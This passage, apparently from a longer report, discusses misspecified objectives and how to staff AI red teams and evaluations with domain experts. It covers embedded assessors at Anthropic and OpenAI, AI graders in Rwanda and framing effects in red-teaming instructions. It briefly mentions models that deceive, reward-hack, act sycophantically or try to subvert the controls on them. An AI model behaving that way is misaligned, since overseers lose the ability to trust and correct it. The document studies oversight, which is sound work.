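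Similar questions came up in the interviews. A model for finding coeliac disease in a general clinic predicted test results accurately, but its developer realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic would have used the model on everyone. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project. In another case, an essay-scoring model did well on a standard measure of agreement with human markers, but it never awarded the top mark. Some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get it, so the company changed the measure.

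Front-line staff can be especially good at catching misspecified objectives because they act on the model's output. Guo and colleagues cite a study of workers who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers' software predicted whether a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another report. The workers wanted to identify children in immediate danger, and they rejected the software's recommendations when they noticed this mismatch.

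Asking about the action would not have found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam or the arithmetic error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet. It is also much easier to see which action mattered once the failure is known. A team would do best to ask this question early, to decide which outcome to measure and which cases to examine.

### The case against relying on experts

Most of these failures are public because somebody noticed them. When specialists review a bad objective and see nothing wrong, there is usually no paper or news story, so the table cannot show how often experts succeed and probably overstates it. But the public record misses some of their best work too. The coeliac project harmed nobody because the team stopped it, and it is known only because a researcher happened to interview the developer.

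Studies that report experts' failures as well as their successes are better evidence. They are also less flattering to the experts, as the doctors' record with the cost score showed. This is a reason to test expert review as carefully as the model.

#### When experts share the proxy

Experts can also be the source of the bad proxy. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee by the damage they see on an X-ray. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade, which could mean that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported rather than the radiologists' grades.

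The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%. Since the network's only input was the images, much of the gap seems to reflect something visible in the knee that the grades don't measure. A model trained to match radiologists' grades would have missed it too. Asking more radiologists would not have helped if they all used the same scale.

This is a serious objection to treating professional judgement as the final standard, but the patients, who are also domain experts, had the missing knowledge. Two of the researchers, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, had already seen in the cost study a racial gap that was not visible in a standard medical measure. Reported pain is itself a proxy, though, and the result does not show which patients would benefit from surgery. The practical answer is to compare measures from people who know the problem in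 different ways, and to investigate where the measures differ.

#### When experts miss errors in AI text

A newer worry is that experts may not notice when a fluent AI answer is wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained serious mistakes, inserted by the researchers, for the other. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the group with the flawed suggestions scored 76% and the other group 90%. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so if the mistakes affected only them, they lost about 20 points on average.

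The trial shows that the AI course was not enough to protect the participants, who had all taken it. Ashoo, a physician, writes that the course made no difference, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group for comparison.

Other evidence is mixed. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant benefit. An older intensive care simulation, *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, concluded that most unsafe recommendations would be stopped. In *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

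That is a large improvement, but the same review warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also considers missing information harder to detect than invented facts. This matters for objectives because a bad proxy usually leaves something out, such as untreated illness or the purpose of a photograph, and an expert who reads only the model's answer will struggle to notice. Most of the successful reviewers in the table could compare the answer with something else, such as patient records, published research or their own archive. The trials are therefore evidence against relying on an expert's reading of the output alone, but much weaker evidence against giving that expert an independent source.

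#### When experts' priorities make training worse

Good advice can do harm if developers apply it at the wrong stage. Doctors consider a missed pneumonia far worse than a false alarm, so developers often penalise missed cases more heavily during training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training a model in the ordinary way and applying the doctors' preference to its predictions afterwards.

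Suppose a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, and a patient's true chance of pneumonia is p. With a standard loss weighted in this way, the best output for the model is

q = 99p ÷ (99p + 1 − p)

A patient with a 1% chance gets an output of 50%, one with a 10% chance gets 92%, and one with a 50% chance gets 99%. The last two patients have very different chances but similar outputs, so training rewards the model less for telling them apart. Autor and colleagues argue that the weighting gives the right incentive for choosing an answer but weakens the incentive to learn from the images.

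Autor and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays, training each model five times. For pneumonia, ordinary training with a later adjustment beat weighted training by 7% on the weighted loss. It also did better on a measure of the final decisions, scoring 0.309 against 0.292. But for an enlarged heart and for infiltration, a sign of fluid or other material in the lung, the final decisions were equally good either way. They also acknowledge that weighting during training might work better when the task is very easy to learn.

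The experiment supports asking experts for the costs and using them to set the threshold for action. When the costs were left out at every stage, models did worse on the weighted measures than models trained with the weights. The ratio of 99 to 1 was the researchers' own example, so the experiment didn't test how well doctors judge such costs. At that ratio, a hospital would follow up any patient whose estimated chance of pneumonia was above 1%. If its doctors later decided that this produced too many false alarms, the hospital could raise the threshold without retraining the model.

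## What the cases imply for staffing red teams and evaluations

AI laboratories look for failures with evaluations and with *red teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Neither helps much if nobody involved can recognise the failure. The leading laboratories now bring in many outsiders to look for failures their own staff might miss.

### Who tests models in late 2026

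In its account of external testing, OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". Its network of clinicians writes ideal answers and grades its models' replies. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, professionals in biosafety, medicine and cybersecurity also try the models on realistic tasks to judge whether a model would help a novice do specialist work. In all these roles, the company decides what to do with the specialists' judgements.

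In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began *embedded assessment*, in which outside evaluators work inside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also from Anthropic, says Accenture will red-team models and test safeguards, drawing on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. A month after the METR announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

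Most of these organisations are experts in AI itself. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure that grades a model). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Such experts are well placed to judge whether a test of deception measures deception. They are less likely to know which reply would endanger a patient with psychosis, so a laboratory still needs clinicians.

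### Rights to publish and to redact

Anthropic and OpenAI offer different terms. The Anthropic column below is based on a Ukrainian report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The OpenAI column is based on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
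|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts |
| What the company can remove from a report | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessors can say about it | Whether they think the redactions justified | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions |

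Transluce's staff will also work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

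METR's first report from inside Anthropic partly answers this criticism. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could also compare the company's private and public statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take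 much of the conclusion on trust.

OpenAI's programme drew criticism for its limits. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds the promise unmet. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

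Access to employees' Slack discussions matters because an assessor who saw only the formal test results for the ChatGPT update could have missed that employees were discussing sycophancy.

### What red teams tend to overlook

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate sets of prompts meant to provoke failures, and found that the practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. This may be partly because red teaming began in the military and spread to computer security, where the danger comes from an enemy, so testers tend to imagine someone trying to break the model.

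The person who told ChatGPT about stopping medication was not trying to make it fail, so a tester who looks only for attackers would have no reason to write such a prompt or to continue the conversation for an hour. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues therefore recommend drawing on domain expertise when defining harm. Their interviews describe how testers think but can't establish how many failures were missed as a result.

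### Doctors' rubrics and AI graders

Reading replies takes up a lot of specialists' time. To save some of it, OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, has clinicians write a rubric for each conversation and a language model mark each item as met or unmet. For a question about treatment, the rubric might require the answer to name the medicine and the dose. The model can apply the same rubric to any number of answers. HealthBench reported that its AI grader, GPT-4.1, matched human experts on all 34 criteria examined.

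*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a study in Rwanda, was less encouraging. The researchers collected mock requests for advice from community health workers, with answers by five language models and by local clinicians. Six general practitioners, recruited through a Rwandan district hospital, rated answers to 524 of these requests on 11 general criteria, using a scale of 1 to 5. Two doctors scored each answer and discussed any difference of more than one point. Five AI graders then scored the answers using the same criteria and four worked examples.

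Williams and colleagues called an AI grader equivalent on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the doctors'. The best grader, Claude 4.1 Opus, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria, and the best combination of graders was equivalent on five. On potential demographic bias, virtually every AI grader gave every answer a perfect score, though the Rwandan doctors saw bias in some of the answers. Combining graders did not help with this criterion because they made the same mistake.

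The type of rubric may explain part of the difference from HealthBench. Checking whether an answer names a dose takes less local knowledge than judging whether it would disadvantage some patients. Software can check answers against a specific rubric, but someone must already know what to include in it.

Some of the disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes, because the doctors favoured answers written by people, which had 2.65 times the odds of a higher score. The researchers also gave the AI graders a simple prompt without local guidelines, and newer models may do better. The AI graders looked useful for noticing missing information, which human reviewers often fail to spot. They were better at this than at noticing irrelevant information.

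Software is also far cheaper than doctors, who earned $9.17 per answer they assessed, while the most expensive AI grader cost about 12 cents. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* considers a national service in which each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asks one question every working day. Even at a tenth of the doctors' fee, checking every answer would cost more than $13 million a year.

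But doctors don't need to check every answer. Over 250 working days, there would be 15 million questions a year. Doctors could check one in 100 answers at full pay for about $1.4 million, and the AI grader could check all of them for about $1.8 million. The doctors' sample would be better for finding demographic bias, while the full check would be better for finding rare errors that the AI grader can detect.

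### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a failure appears in a share p of transcripts, and a reviewer who reads one of those recognises the failure with probability d. The chance of at least one flag in n transcripts is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of transcripts contain a failure (p = 1%) and a reviewer reads 200 of them. A reviewer who recognises half of the failures (d = 0.5) has a 63% chance of catching at least one, and a reviewer who recognises one in 20 (d = 0.05) has a 10% chance. For a 95% chance, the first would have to read about 600 transcripts and the second about 6,000. When failures are rare, a reviewer who is ten times as likely to recognise one can read about a tenth as many transcripts and have the same chance of catching at least one.

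The formula holds only if the transcripts are independent random draws and recognising a failure in one doesn't affect the chance of recognising it in the next. In practice, people tend either to know a warning sign or not, as with the hand gestures in the Chicago tweets. Suppose half of the available reviewers always recognise a failure and half never do. The average d is still 0.5, but one reviewer chosen at random to read all 200 transcripts has only a 43% chance of flagging the failure. If four such reviewers read 50 each, the chance that at least one flags it is 59%. This favours using a variety of reviewers, provided they know different things.

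The formula also leaves out some common problems. If nobody writes a prompt that triggers the failure, p is zero. If the harm shows only across thousands of people, as with the health-spending score, no single transcript will show it. Reviewers also raise false alarms. A reviewer with d = 0.5 who flags 5% of harmless transcripts would average about ten false alarms in 200 transcripts for one real failure.

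None of the studies described here measured d for a red team. A laboratory could estimate it by hiding known failures among ordinary transcripts and counting how many each reviewer finds.

### Which specialists to choose

A good first step is to recruit people who deal with the consequences of acting on the model's output. For a chatbot that discusses mental health, this might be a crisis counsellor as well as a psychiatrist. For a coding agent, it would be someone who maintains software.

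The evidence for including domain experts in red teams and evaluations is fairly good. Maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, Chicago residents saw threats that trained students missed, and Rwandan doctors saw bias that software did not detect. In each case, the specialists and the others judged the same material. But the studies mostly compared judgements, so they cannot prove that the specialists were right each time. None of the studies compared a red team of specialists with one of generalists on the same model.

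Specialists also disagree with each other, as the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies did. A laboratory should therefore ask for their reasons before combining their grades.

The improvement in AI graders is a stronger argument for hiring fewer specialists. A laboratory could use AI graders for the criteria on which they have matched local experts, and keep the experts for the remaining criteria. It would need to repeat the comparison for each new grader, language and group of users. In Rwanda, four of the five AI graders differed more from the doctors' scores when they assessed answers in Kinyarwanda than when they assessed answers in English.

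### How early to involve them

Specialists can question the label before there is a model to test. The cases clearly show that late repairs can be slow. They are weaker evidence that an early expert would have prevented the problems, since the pneumonia doctors spoke up only when they saw the rule. An early meeting therefore needs something concrete to discuss, such as 20 past cases with their labels or a description of what a user will do with each answer.

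There is also an argument for testing large language models during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model does not cover. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about internal use doesn't depend on who does the testing.

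Some outside assessors already get early access to models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

The main objection to involving specialists early is secrecy, because an unfinished model reveals a company's plans. Early findings can also go out of date as training continues. A laboratory can avoid much of both problems by having specialists discuss the objective and the likely harms without seeing the model, while a smaller approved group tests successive versions.

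### Open or scripted tasks

The ChatGPT update suggests using open sessions to find new problems that prepared evaluations miss, though it is only one case and the testers' warning was vague.

Even an open session needs instructions, and their wording may affect what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some named one risk, such as cybersecurity, while others asked for any harmful behaviour. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

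Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which AI agents did the testing. They took real instructions from five organisations and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded less often at the middle level of detail than when the instructions named a broad risk, such as physical harm, or one very specific harm. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm.

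The result about detail is firmer because the researchers deliberately varied the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets could explain the pattern. People may also respond differently from AI agents. A success rate is itself a proxy, so an attacker who repeats one trick 100 times may score higher than one who discovers five different problems.

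The experiment therefore doesn't show that a psychiatrist would do better without a definition of harm. But it supports Feffer and colleagues' advice to publish the instructions along with the results, because a finding of no serious failures could mean little if the instructions steered testers away from such failures.

Scripted tests are quick, and a company can run the same test on every version. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A laboratory can get the benefits of both formats by starting with open sessions and turning each confirmed failure into a scripted test. It should keep holding open sessions, because the scripted tests cover only failures somebody has already found.

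### Who may block a release

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies with 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that the frameworks were often unclear about who makes the final decision on a release or can veto it. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. A company may do more than its framework promises, but outsiders cannot hold it to practices it hasn't written down.

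The cases offer only weak evidence on whether a veto would help, since OpenAI's testers had none and JPMorgan's reviewers did not use theirs.

Letting specialists put a temporary hold on a release might work better than giving them a permanent veto. By describing a specific failure and the people it could hurt, a specialist could delay the release for a week while others investigate. Someone who isn't responsible for the product's growth would then decide whether to release it. Users would keep the previous version in the meantime.

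The rule would delay some harmless updates. In the earlier example of 100 updates, testers objected to 26, and 18 of those were harmless. Holding each of the 18 for a week would add up to 18 weeks of needless delay, although some holds could overlap. That may be acceptable for a change in a chatbot's personality, but much harder to accept for an update that fixes a security hole, so the rule needs an emergency exception that requires a named person to give the reason in writing.

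Embedded assessors could also have the power to stop a launch, but a company might then admit fewer of them or choose more agreeable ones. Transluce already needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends. The power to publish is weaker, but it lets assessors report what they found without becoming responsible for the launch decision.

### How to record dissent

A short written objection from OpenAI's testers would have made clear what they were warning about. Such a note should name the suspected failure, the people at risk and the evidence that would change the reviewer's mind. Reviewers should write it before they see the A/B test results, because favourable numbers can make a doubt seem not worth mentioning.

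METR's reviews are a good example of how to record changes of opinion. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of part of an Anthropic risk report, with a list of the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also states what non-public material the reviewers had seen, including five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement on whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. Transluce plans to list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

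No case shows that such records prevent a bad release, but they take little effort to keep. The most likely objection is that they create legal and commercial risks. Staff who expect a lawyer or a journalist to read their objections may write less, or raise them aloud instead. A company could keep the full record private, give it to a board committee and publish a summary, as OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce partly does.

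Staff also need a way to escalate serious warnings that managers ignore. In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the result the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had advised OpenAI on the policy, so it isn't a fully independent judge. Most doubts about a model are too minor or vague for a whistleblowing channel, and an ordinary log would suit them better.

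After a few dozen releases, a company could compare the log with what happened to users and roughly estimate how often each kind of reviewer is right.
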